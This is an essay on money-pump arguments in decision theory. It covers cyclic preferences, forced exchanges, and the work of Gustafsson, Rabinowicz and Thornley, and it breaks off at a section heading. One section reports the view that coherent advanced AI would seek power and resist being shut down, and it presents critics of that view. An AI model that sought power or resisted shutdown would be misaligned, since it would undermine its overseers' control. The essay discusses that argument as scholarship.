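# Whether real agents, including AI systems, ever face forced sequences of exchanges

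## What a money pump is, and what it assumes about having to trade

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational, especially circular ones. A common reply is that the agent can decline to trade. The strength of this reply depends partly on whether people, firms and machines can in fact keep what they have, or whether their circumstances force them to exchange it.

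### The dean and the three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A professor has been offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. There are two other contracts, B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first carries more prestige for only slightly less money. But the professor prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in prestige. The dean knows these preferences and hints that C might be available for a payment. The professor pays $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean is hinting at C again.

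An agent's holding is what it has before an offer; the professor's first holding is A. An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) interprets "prefer" behaviorally, so that an agent prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when the choice is between the two. Gustafsson means something more psychological, a disposition to rank the options mentally when comparing them. Bales's interpretation suits predicting what a machine will do because it requires no view about the machine's inner life.

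Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper. In the original example, which Levy quotes at length in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, a department head starts from the assistant professorship and charges $25 for each swap.

Cyclic preferences can arise in ordinary situations. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better, so they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Committees can also have cyclic preferences, even when no member does. In Bales's example of a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer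 X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle.

People can lose money this way even without a greedy dean to exploit them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site about AI, repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. But the traveler could stay in San Jose, just as the professor could keep the first contract and leave the office. Neither story gives a reason why they would have to trade.

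### The standard pump as three decisions

Philosophers usually work with a simpler version in which only the last trade carries a fee. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) points out that the other fees are unnecessary, because one payment for something the agent already had is enough. A soured option, written A−, is option A with a small loss attached, such as a fee. The argument assumes that if an agent prefers A to B at all, some fee is small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. This assumption rules out agents that avoid the pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

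The agent begins with A. Throughout, it prefers A− to B, B to C, C to A, and A to A−. It also prefers C to A−, as one would expect given that it prefers C to A. It then faces up to three decisions.

1. Holding A, it can accept C or keep A.
2. If it accepted C, it can now accept B or keep C.
3. If it accepted B, it can now accept A− or keep B.

Keeping what it has ends the series at any point, so the agent finishes with A, C, B or A−.

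Suppose first that the agent treats each decision as its last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, so it accepts each trade in turn. It ends up with A less a fee, when it could have kept A for nothing.

Making a plan does not necessarily help. Gustafsson considers an agent that surveys all four possible endings, picks an acceptable one and starts toward it without asking whether it will later abandon the plan. The agent cannot simply pick the best ending, because for every ending there is another that it prefers. A more lenient rule excludes only A−, because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats. B is therefore a permissible goal, and the agent trades twice to reach it. At the third decision A is no longer available, the choice is between B and A−, and the agent pays to get A−.

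An agent that reasons backwards from the final decision does better. At the third decision it would trade B for A−, so accepting B at the second decision means ending with A−. It prefers C to A−, so at the second decision it would keep C. Accepting C at the first decision therefore means ending with C, which it prefers to A. So the agent accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and stops with C, having paid nothing, even though its preferences are still circular.

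The escape depends on the agent standing still at the second decision, that is, ending the step with C undiminished and at no cost. The outcome could be different if C spoiled while the agent held it, or if keeping C were not an option.

Gustafsson does not find the standard pump very convincing. He holds that a fair test must let the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. An agent who knows the series can reason backwards as above. (He and Wlodek Rabinowicz have a different pump that works on backward reasoners even though they are free to refuse, which bears on the first of the three views below.) His test of exploitation also compares the agent's result with that of a plan to refuse every offer and keep the original holding, so the pump requires that such a plan exists.

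### Forced actions, forced exchanges and forced sequences

"The agent has to do something" can mean several things, and arguments about money pumps go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

An agent faces a forced action when it must output something at a given step. That output can be a null action, which the rules or software accept but which starts no exchange. For example, a poker player must act when their turn comes, but if nobody has bet yet, they can check, which leaves the cards and chips as they were. "Wait", "hold" and "pass" are other null actions.

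An exchange is forced when no action available to the agent at a given step lets it keep what it has. Suppose an airline cancels a morning flight. A passenger with a seat on it can take a refund, take the evening flight, or do nothing and keep a useless ticket, but none of these options preserves the seat. A forced exchange need not be a bad one, since the passenger may turn out to prefer the evening flight.

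An agent can be forced to act without being forced to make an exchange, as at the poker table. An exchange can also be forced on someone who doesn't have to act, as when a taxi is stuck in traffic and the fare keeps rising while the passenger does nothing. So a rule requiring a system to produce an output every second does not by itself show that the system must keep making exchanges, nor does permission to stay silent show that it can avoid them.

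A forced sequence is several forced exchanges in a row. For example, a student whose one-year leases are never renewed has to change rooms every summer until the degree ends. Trading through three options and back to the first takes more than one exchange, so a single forced exchange, such as one caused by a canceled flight, is weak evidence that anyone could be led through such a cycle. Even a forced sequence is not enough for a money pump, because the student may never pay for a room they could have kept.

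A forced choice also reveals less about an agent's preferences than it seems to. Levy discusses a version of the argument, from a 2013 paper by Gustafsson, that removes the trades and stipulates that the agent must pick one of the three contracts at once. Levy replies that this guarantees the agent will choose something but leaves open what it prefers when all three are available. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a related point with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone forced to choose between them may pick arbitrarily without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make the person prefer the egg, and for many people it would not. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. Both replies seem right to me about forced action. If an agent must produce an output at every step, an observer gets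 a record of its choices, but that record may or may not imply a stable ranking.

Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if the agent's own preferences, together with the rules of rational choice, require it to go along with the exploitation at each step. Even in a forcing pump, the agent may be physically free to decline every trade. In his example of a non-forcing pump, an agent has a preferential gap between an apple and an orange, and the gap persists even if the apple comes with a small fee. The agent might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the apple with the fee, losing money for nothing, but its preferences did not require both swaps. Thornley uses "non-forcing" in the same sense. "Forced exchange", by contrast, describes the agent's situation, whatever its preferences.

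### Why AI enters the argument

Some writers on AI claim that capable systems will not be exploitable, and infer that such systems will act as expected-utility maximizers. The inference matters to them because it would let them predict how machines that nobody has built yet will behave. Thornley traces it to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and notes that people who make it typically go on to expect such systems to seek power and resist being shut down. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for Arbital, starts by asking why an AI should care about a formalism that happens to be popular in textbooks. The money pump is meant to answer this by showing that an agent that departs from the formalism can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

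An expected-utility maximizer chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. Expected utility replaces the pounds with numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the coin's chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. In Bales's notation, the expected utility of an act *a* is

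EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. The system need not calculate any of this. The prediction is only that it will behave as if it did.

Bales lays out the inference in its plainest form. A mathematical result, called a representation theorem, shows that an agent will behave as if maximizing expected utility provided that its preferences meet four conditions:

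- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The professor in the dean's office violates this.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers B to some gambles between A and C and prefers other such gambles to B.
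- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third option.

The argument then adds two premises. The first is that, for each condition, someone can offer an agent that violates it a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to such losses, because developers face competition and will put great effort into making it competent. Together these premises imply that advanced AI will meet all four conditions.

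Bales rejects both premises. Nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity, and he doubts that training will remove weaknesses that no one is in a position to exploit. Thornley attacks the case for completeness. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximization in order to study power-seeking, but says in a footnote that he is skeptical of justifying that assumption this way.

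Training and competition would push harder against a circular preference the more often it leaves its owner worse off. If a system can always refuse to trade, it can easily protect itself, and training may have little to correct. A system forced through a sequence of trades can't protect itself this way, though it may have other defenses. There are three competing views on this.

One view is that an agent can refuse to trade, so it need never lose anything by having cyclic preferences. Another is that an agent's situation changes even if it doesn't trade, because holdings decay and deadlines pass whether or not anyone makes an offer. A third is that it doesn't matter how often forced sequences occur, because the money pump is a thought experiment that exposes a fault in the preferences themselves.

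## The view that an agent can refuse to trade

The usual source for this view is the philosopher Frederic Schick's article *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). A Dutch book is a set of bets, sold by a bookmaker, that each look fair to the buyer but together lose the buyer money whatever happens. Schick objected that Dutch book and money pump arguments assume that values add up, so that anyone who finds each transaction worthwhile must also find the whole set worthwhile. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees about bets offered all at once, because a person can think each bet fair, work out that together they guarantee a loss, and refuse them all.

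Similarly, the professor in the dean's office thinks it worth $20 to swap contract B for contract A, but that judgment about a single swap does not commit the professor to paying for it at the end of a series that began with contract A. Someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing", in Schick's phrase, can reject the next offer and stop the money pump. The philosopher David Lewis similarly remarked that one can refuse to do business with crafty bookmakers.

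An agent that can refuse to trade may still end up worse off, depending on when it notices the pump. In the three-step pump, the agent starts with A and only the last trade carries a fee. If it notices after one trade, it can stop with C, which it prefers to A. If it notices after two, it can stop with B and avoid the fee, but it likes B less than A.

Schick also explained how refusing can fit the agent's preferences. As Gustafsson reports it, an agent that prefers A− to B may still prefer B to the more specific outcome of getting A− when it could have kept A. Under this description, the agent does not want to make the last trade. Some distinctions of this kind are plainly reasonable. Levy borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome about Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it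 cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome, so the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and his preferences are no longer circular.

Gustafsson accepts that a person may care about cowardice. He denies that the same is true of a missed chance to keep A, because by the last trade that chance has gone and the agent can do nothing about it. He also points out that if any difference in history could make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices would count as irrational. The second point is a good argument against unlimited redescription, but it is less clear that a person who refuses to buy back what they owned an hour ago is making a mistake.

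### Looking ahead and planning ahead

An agent that knows the offers and reasons backwards from the last one escapes the three-step pump, so it does better than an agent that catches on halfway. Rabinowicz shows that such an agent also escapes pumps with any number of options in the cycle, any number of rounds, and a small fee for every trade, provided the offers stop as soon as it refuses one. The agent correctly predicts where its trading will end and makes the first trade only if it prefers that outcome to what it holds, so it never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with.

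The agent will not complete a single round either. If it traded all the way around the cycle and ended with some option, it would have had the same option earlier, after paying fewer fees, and would have done better to stop there. Edward McClennen, a philosopher who otherwise distrusted backward reasoning, came to the same view of the standard pump in *A critique of the pragmatic arguments*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He thought money pumps work only on shortsighted agents.

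McClennen's own remedy, which he called resolute choice, was to make a plan and keep to it. A resolute agent looks at all the outcomes it could reach, settles on one worth choosing, and makes each move that leads there. It may, for example, decide at the start to make no trades that would lead to its being exploited. Unlike the unsuccessful planner of the previous section, which set out to get B but then paid for A−, the resolute agent stops at B because that was the plan. Rabinowicz explains that, on this proposal, commitment changes how the agent later evaluates its options. Before it starts, the agent would prefer the last trade to stopping. After adopting the plan and carrying out the first two steps, it regards stopping as the only choice worth making.

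Resolute choice needs an ending that is worth choosing. With some circular preferences, which Rabinowicz calls benign, the agent can still choose sensibly from the whole set, perhaps by treating every option in the circle as equally good. In the cycles he calls vicious, no option is worth choosing because another always beats it, so the resolute agent has no plan to adopt. McClennen avoided the problem by assuming that an agent always has some option worth choosing.

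The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden prove a more general result in *On money pumps* (2001). They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement of "maximal opportunism", which stops an agent from avoiding money pumps by passing up gains. They show that behavior can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They have to add two further conditions to opportunism to recover the textbook agent, whose choices follow a single ranking.

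This result is the strongest formal support for the view because it shows that an observer who knows only that an agent avoids being pumped cannot infer that the agent has consistent preferences. Consistent preferences may be one way to avoid being pumped, but inconsistent agents can also avoid it by behaving in one of the safe ways. The result does not establish how often they do so.

### Two rules for options the agent cannot rank

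The case for refusing is clearest when the agent has a preferential gap. In the example from the previous section, let the apple be A and the orange be B. The agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either, so it may swap A for B and then B for A−. It gets the second offer only if it accepts the first. Two simple rules keep it from trading A for A− in this way.

The economist Michael Mandler's rule is status quo maintenance: keep what you have unless the alternative is a clear improvement.

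1. The agent holds A and could have B. It does not prefer B, so it keeps A.
2. The offer of A− never arises, because the agent never gets B. Had the agent owned B from the start, it would have kept B at this step for the same reason.

Elliott Thornley, whose argument against coherence theorems is covered in the previous section, proposes a different rule, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down.

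1. The agent holds A and could have B. It has turned nothing down yet, so it may do either. Suppose that it takes B. It has now turned down A.
2. It holds B and could have A−. Since A− is worse than A, the rule excludes it, and the agent keeps B.

Under Mandler's rule the agent ends with A, and under Thornley's it ends with A or B. Neither agent pays anything or acts against a preference. An agent following Mandler's rule keeps A no matter how often it is offered B, C or D, as long as it cannot rank them against A, so what it ends up with depends heavily on what it started with. Thornley's rule lets the agent trade freely and blocks only the trades that would complete a losing sequence.

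To follow Mandler's rule, an agent must know what it holds and be able to keep it. To follow Thornley's, it must remember what it has turned down. Suppose two agents hold B and are both offered A−. The first gave up A to get B, and the second never had the chance of A. Thornley's rule requires the first agent to refuse but allows the second to accept.

Defenders of money-pump arguments object to that dependence on the past. Gustafsson assumes what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect what it is rational to choose now. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on an online forum, criticizes the arguments as unrealistic because of this assumption, but does not defend cyclic preferences.

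Gustafsson agrees that the two-offer pump fails, but he gives a different reason. An agent that accepts B might later accept A−, and accepting B cannot lead to anything it prefers to A, so a careful agent refuses the first trade. He then uses the same carefulness to build a pump that works, the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds A and receives up to four offers in turn: A−, then A−− (A with a larger fee), then B, then B− (B with a fee). Accepting any of them ends the series.

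The careful agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it might take B− or keep A, since it cannot rank them. It would therefore accept B at the third offer, because refusing risks getting B− and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. This makes the second offer a choice between A−− and B, which it also cannot rank, so it might take A−−. Refusing A− at the first offer therefore risks getting A−− and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A−. So the agent accepts A− at the first offer, even though it could have kept A.

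Both rules defeat this pump. The agent that maintains the status quo refuses all four offers because none is a clear improvement on A. Thornley's rule removes the risks by excluding B− once the agent has refused B, and A−− once it has refused A−. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A, which is better than A−, or to B, which is no worse, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson replies that at the last offer the agent does not prefer A to B−, so it is hard to see why taking B− would be irrational. Perhaps it would not be, but Thornley's rule does not depend on that. The rule requires only that an agent may keep A when it does not prefer B− to A, and Gustafsson's own account of preferential gaps permits this. An agent can therefore follow the rule out of habit and keep its money, whether or not rationality requires the habit.

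### What happens when the agent cannot keep what it has

Suppose a student's lease runs out in June. The student can sign for room A or move into temporary lodgings that close in August. In August, a student in the lodgings must choose between room B and room A with an added fee (A−). As before, the student prefers A to A− and cannot rank B against either. The student cannot stay put on either date, and so faces two forced exchanges in a row.

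Status quo maintenance no longer helps. In June it recommends keeping a room that the student has to leave, and in August it recommends keeping lodgings that are about to close. The rule offers no guidance on which new room to take. The student could choose the lodgings in June and A− in August, and end up paying extra for a room that was available without the fee. (Strictly speaking this is not a money pump, because the student never held A and had no way to keep the original room. The waste is the same.)

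Thornley's rule still works here. The student turned down A in June and A− is worse than A, so the student takes B in August. The rule requires an acceptable option at each step, and B is one even though the student never held it. Keeping what one has is the most reliable way to have such an option, though not the only one. If B is let to someone else before August and only A− remains, every choice open to the student breaks the rule. A student who knew in June that this would happen should have signed for A. A student who could not have known was unlucky, which is not evidence of a fault in the student's preferences.

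Mandler's rule fails at the first forced exchange, because the agent can no longer keep what it holds. Thornley's rule fails only when the remaining options are all worse than something the agent has passed up. An agent that remembers what it has passed up and has several alternatives can follow Thornley's rule through a long forced sequence, but the rule may fail even in a short one if the alternatives run out.

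### People who may decline to choose

If the view is right about people, forcing them to choose should cause some of the inconsistency that experimenters observe. Many arbitrary choices, like the one between the egg and the wedding album, can easily form cycles. Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues tested this in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), with two experiments that used real goods. Some participants had to choose from every menu, as is normal in economics experiments. Others could put off choosing at a small cost. When participants in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of the first group.

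Part of this difference is probably due to selection, because people who can defer will tend to do so on the menus they find hardest, leaving the easier choices. That would be a serious flaw in a test of whether deferral improves people's judgment. It is less of a problem for the refusal view, which holds that people make mistakes where they have no settled preference and can avoid those mistakes by not choosing there.

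The experiments show inconsistent choices, but not that the inconsistency leads to losses. Participants chose from menus, and nobody led them through a series of trades back to a good they had owned. Those who deferred gave something up to avoid a difficult choice, so even they did not strictly keep what they started with. Finding out how many people would refuse a losing series of trades would take an experiment in which they already own a good and can keep it for free. The results do give a reason to distrust preferences inferred from forced choices, including those in tests of language models.

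### The exploiter who comes back

Rabinowicz once accepted that foresight stops the money pump, but in 1997 he found a version that it does not stop. The exploiter in the standard version leaves as soon as the agent refuses an offer, but Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter repeats any refused offer at the next stage.

If the three-step pump has exactly three offers in all, the agent's final holding depends only on how many it accepts: A for none, C for one, B for two and A− for three. The agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B. So, whatever it has done before, it prefers the result of one more trade.

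At the last stage the agent will accept, since no further offers will follow. At the second stage it knows that it will trade at the last, so refusing means one more trade and accepting means two. It prefers the result of two, so it accepts. Likewise, at the first stage, refusing leads to B and accepting leads to A−, so it accepts again. The agent therefore takes all three offers and pays. Rabinowicz proves by induction that this happens with any number of options and stages, as long as the fees never become large enough to reverse a preference.

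The agent can refuse to trade at every stage, and if it refused three times it would keep A. But refusing once only postpones the trade, and the agent can foresee that it will accept later. An agent that considers each offer only as it comes is also exploited by this pump, because at each stage it prefers what the exploiter offers to what it holds.

Gustafsson discusses a weakness in the argument. Backward reasoning requires the agent to trust that it will choose sensibly later, even at stages it could reach only by choosing foolishly. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would then blunder and stop with C. Refusing leads to B after the two later trades. The agent prefers B to C, so it refuses the first offer and ends with B without paying a fee. In that case accepting would have been a mistake, and an agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to expect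 another.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this difficulty. The agent has the usual cyclic preferences and starts with A. It knows in advance that it will receive up to three offers to exchange A for something else, and that accepting one ends the series.

1. It can accept A− or refuse.
2. If it refused, it can accept B or refuse.
3. If it refused again, it can accept C or keep A.

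At the third offer, the agent would accept C, which it prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so it would accept B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, so it accepts A−, which it prefers to B. It has then paid for A, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

This argument does not assume that the agent would still trust itself after a mistake. Suppose that the agent could rationally refuse both A− and B. It would then still trust itself to take C at the end, so in refusing B it would be giving up B for C, contrary to its preferences. It therefore cannot rationally refuse both. Now suppose that it could rationally refuse A−. It would then take B, so it would be giving up A− for B, again contrary to its preferences. The only rational option left is to accept A−, after which the agent has no further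 decisions to make.

The loss can be large. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every option comes with an extra penny, it will pay more than $1,000,000 at the first step of a longer series of the same kind. The philosophical argument does not depend on the size of the payment, and Schick noted that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough.

An agent with no foresight loses nothing in the Upfront Money Pump. It refuses A− and B because it prefers A to both, then takes C, which it prefers to A. The standard pump exploits this agent but not one that looks ahead, and the upfront pump exploits only the one that looks ahead. An exploiter who can use only one of these pumps therefore needs to know how the victim reasons as well as what it prefers. Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter does not need to know how the victim reasons, but must keep returning with more offers.

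One defense is that the agent cannot get A at the first step, because it cannot make its later self refuse C, so taking A− is the best it can do. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is sensible given the agent's preferences, but says that this is what is wrong with the preferences, because their circular structure is why the agent cannot rely on itself.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes another defense, self-regulation. The agent avoids, where it can, any move that might lead by permissible steps to an ending it would not have picked from the full list. Nobody with these preferences would pick A− from a list that also included A, so the agent refuses the first offer. Cubitt and Sugden had suggested something similar. Gustafsson replies that, by the proof above, the self-regulating agent still chooses irrationally when it refuses. He also constructs a more complicated pump, using gambles,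 in which every first move leads to something the agent would not have picked, so the agent cannot use self-regulation to decide which to avoid.

Ahmed responds to the first point that the self-regulating agent keeps its money in the Upfront Money Pump, whether or not it is irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question, which is whether rationality allows cyclic preferences. But it is highly relevant to whether agents with such preferences will actually lose things, because a policy that keeps an agent out of a pump protects it just as well even if philosophers consider the policy irrational.

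### Sticking to a plan

McClennen's resolute agent avoids the Upfront Money Pump by resolving at the start to refuse all three offers, then refusing them and keeping A. Its refusal of the third offer is hard to explain, because at that point it holds A and could have C, which it prefers. Gustafsson considers possible explanations and finds something wrong with each.

The agent might act against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the preference is supposed to take account of everything the agent cares about. Following the plan gives a better result than never having made it, which was a good reason to adopt it at the first offer, when the alternative was to lose the fee. But this doesn't justify following the plan at the third offer, when the alternative is C, which the agent prefers to what the plan will give it.

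Adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences, as McClennen suggested, so that it prefers A by the third offer. The agent then escapes the pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences. Gustafsson regards that as a win for the money-pump argument, which concludes that the agent must give them up. Alternatively, the plan might make it impossible for the agent to accept the offer. In that case, the agent could bind itself at the start, an option that the original problem did not include. An exploiter could also set up a version in which binding itself costs the agent more than the fee.

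Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plans for their own sake. It would then see the last choice as between A with the plan kept and C with the plan broken, and could prefer the first. Gustafsson thinks that merely having made a plan is no reason to follow it once its purpose has gone. This is his least persuasive objection, at least as a claim about people, many of whom value keeping their resolutions. His argument depends on a view about what people may reasonably care about, and he acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

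Thornley's rule would also keep this agent at A. Having refused A−, it could not take B, which is worse than A−, and having refused B, it could not take C, which is worse than B. But the rule then requires the agent to turn down C when it would prefer to accept it, which raises the same objection as following a plan against one's preferences. An agent that merely cannot rank its options can follow the rule without turning down anything it prefers, so the refusal view is more defensible for preferential gaps than for cycles.

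Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen and Gustafsson. He denies that resolute choice changes the problem by adding an option. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he writes; it could deviate at each step and decides each time not to. But he treats this as a form of self-control, which varies between people, can improve with practice, and usually works better over short periods than long ones. He recommends that agents consider only plans they expect to carry out. Someone with strong self-control can therefore plan to refuse all three offers, while someone without it should assume they will give in at the third and may do best to pay at the first.

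Rabinowicz does not conclude that the second person is irrational. He compares that person to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can sell the wife y for x, then sell the husband z for y, then sell the wife x for z, collecting a fee each time. Neither spouse has circular preferences, and both may know what is happening, but neither controls what the other does. A person who cannot bind their later self is in much the same position and can lose overall through a series of decisions that are each sensible.

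The couple could protect themselves by agreeing to refuse the trader, and a resolute agent does the same by planning to refuse and keeping to the plan. Either way, refusing preserves x only if x will still be there after the last refusal. It doesn't help if the trader can wait until x spoils or the lease on it runs out.

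## The view that the world does not let an agent stand still

Refusing a trade protects an agent only if it can keep what it has, and according to the second view, agents often can't. A person who turns down every offer still gets hungry, owes rent and misses trains. Doing nothing is also a choice with consequences, so an agent whose choices are inconsistent can waste what it has even if nobody tries to exploit it.

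On this view, inconsistent choices can leave an agent worse off even when nobody is exploiting it, and the agent cannot avoid those choices by doing nothing. The best-known examples support the first claim much better than the second.

### Forced options and everyday bets

The philosopher William James gave the classic definition of a forced choice in *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture defending the right to religious faith without conclusive evidence. James calls a decision between two hypotheses an option, and says an option is forced when there is "no standing place outside of the alternative". Choosing whether to go out with an umbrella or without one is not forced, because a person can stay in. "Either love me or hate me" is not forced either, because a person can be indifferent. "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because the two alternatives cover every possibility.

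James thought religion posed a forced option. Someone who waits for proof avoids an error if religion is false, but if it is true they lose its benefits as surely as if they had rejected it. James compares this to a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he is not sure she will turn out to be an angel. The man loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else. James says we may wait if we like, but we do so "at our peril". The lecture ends with a passage from the judge James Fitzjames Stephen about people on a mountain pass in snow and mist. They will freeze if they stand still and fall to their deaths if they take the wrong road, and they do not know whether there is a right one.

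James's definition is too broad to settle whether agents can stand still, because any offer can be put in the form "accept this or go without it". The professor in the dean's office faces that choice about contract C, but can go without it and keep contract A, losing nothing. Waiting is bad for the agents in James's examples because the woman may marry someone else and the pass is cold, not because of the form of the choice. The people on the pass face a forced exchange, since nothing they can do will keep them as warm as they are.

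James was also most interested in momentous options, such as an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, which would probably never come again. An option is trivial if the opportunity is not unique or the decision can be reversed. A money pump requires opportunities that recur, because the agent has to get back to something it gave up. James's momentous choices come only once, so they are poorly suited to a money pump.

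The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey applied a similar idea to ordinary life in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly people believe things by how they would bet. He defended this method by remarking that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Going to the station, for example, is a bet that a train will run. If it doesn't run, the person can lose a morning, even though nobody took the other side of the bet.

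Ramsey says that a person who doubted the train enough would decline the bet and stay at home, so his example allows the person to avoid the bet. A defender of the second view can answer that staying at home is also a bet, because the person misses the train if it runs. That is true, but missing a trip is different from losing something one already has, since the person at home gives up a possible gain and may keep everything else.

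Relying on compulsion also raises a difficulty. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, lists the familiar objections to Ramsey's claim that a "cunning better" could exploit inconsistent beliefs. One is that a sure loss is no sign of irrationality if the person had to bet. Armendt thinks this misses the point of Ramsey's argument, but it is a fair concern about forced exchanges. Someone who loses a toe to frostbite on the mountain pass has not necessarily chosen badly. The loss counts against their preferences only if one of their remaining choices was better.

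### Stamps, a dial and a lawn

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson related money pumps to everyday life in a 1993 paper, "Money-Pumps, Self-Torturers and the Demons of Real Life". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, which Hansson wrote with Till Grüne-Yanoff, takes its main example of a money pump from that paper. A stamp collector with circular preferences enters a shop with stamp A and pays the dealer 10 cents for each swap until she has stamp A again, much as the professor did with the dean.

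According to the entry, the pump works only if the collector can weigh stamps and money together. A loss without an exploiter requires a similar ability, though it may involve time or effort instead of money. The collector's case does not support the second view, because she is dealing with someone who profits from her and she can leave the shop.

The self-torturer in Hansson's title comes from an older thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Doctors have given a person an implant that causes pain, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each one-step increase makes a negligible difference to the pain. Once a week, the person can raise the setting by one for $10,000 or leave it alone, but can never lower it. Someone who always raises it will have $10 million after about 19 years, but will be in so much pain that they would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

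This person loses badly although nobody takes money from them. But Quinn's rules explicitly allow them to "stay put" every week, so nothing forces them to continue. Stopping early is important because they cannot go back.

Rabinowicz describes a more ordinary case with a similar structure. People can save time by walking across a lawn. One more crossing never does visible damage, so another always seems worthwhile. After enough crossings, however, the time saved does not make up for how bad the lawn looks. If x₀ is the untouched lawn and xₙ the lawn after *n* crossings, each state is better than the one before it, but x₀ is better than xₙ. Rabinowicz cites Hansson's paper for further examples of how circular preferences arise.

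No one can trade xₙ for x₀, so the cycle is never completed. Losses with an exploiter and losses without one often differ in this way. The stamp dealer has a reason to offer stamp A again, because the collector will pay for it. The walkers, who have no exploiter, end up with a lawn they like less than the one they started with.

Whether the walkers can stand still depends on why they are walking. Someone out for a stroll can turn around, but someone who has to reach the other side every morning must give up either a few minutes or a little grass, and so faces a forced exchange each time. This comes close to what the second view needs, since the forced exchanges repeat, the preferences are circular, and nobody is exploiting anyone. It is not strictly a money pump, because the commuter could have kept the lawn only by giving up a few minutes each morning. Doing so was still the better choice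 overall, and it was available every time.

### The traveler who pays for taxis

Steve Omohundro's traveler, who wastes money on taxis between three cities, is the most familiar example of an agent losing money without being exploited. In the version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the traveler prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. At $50 a ride, one full circuit costs $150. The drivers charge ordinary fares for an ordinary service, and they need not know one another or anything about the traveler's preferences.

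None of the rides was forced, but the example is harder to dismiss than it looks because taxis don't go away when someone declines a ride. A taxi stand thus resembles Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter, whom an agent's foresight does not stop.

Suppose the traveler has three days, can take one ride a day, and cares only about where they end up and how much they have paid. This is the three-offer pump from the previous section, with fares in place of fees, so a traveler who reasons backwards will take all three rides if the fares are small enough. An ordinary taxi service with no interest in exploiting anyone can therefore have the same effect as a persistent exploiter. But a traveler who declined all three rides would still be in San Francisco with their money.

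Omohundro's example makes the large assumption that the traveler cares only about where they end up. Most people who visit Berkeley get something out of being there. A contributor to the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that preferences can be about whole histories, and that someone who likes going around a circle can have consistent preferences even while paying for every circuit. The example shows waste only if the rides and visits aren't worth the fares to the traveler.

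### Alice's fruit

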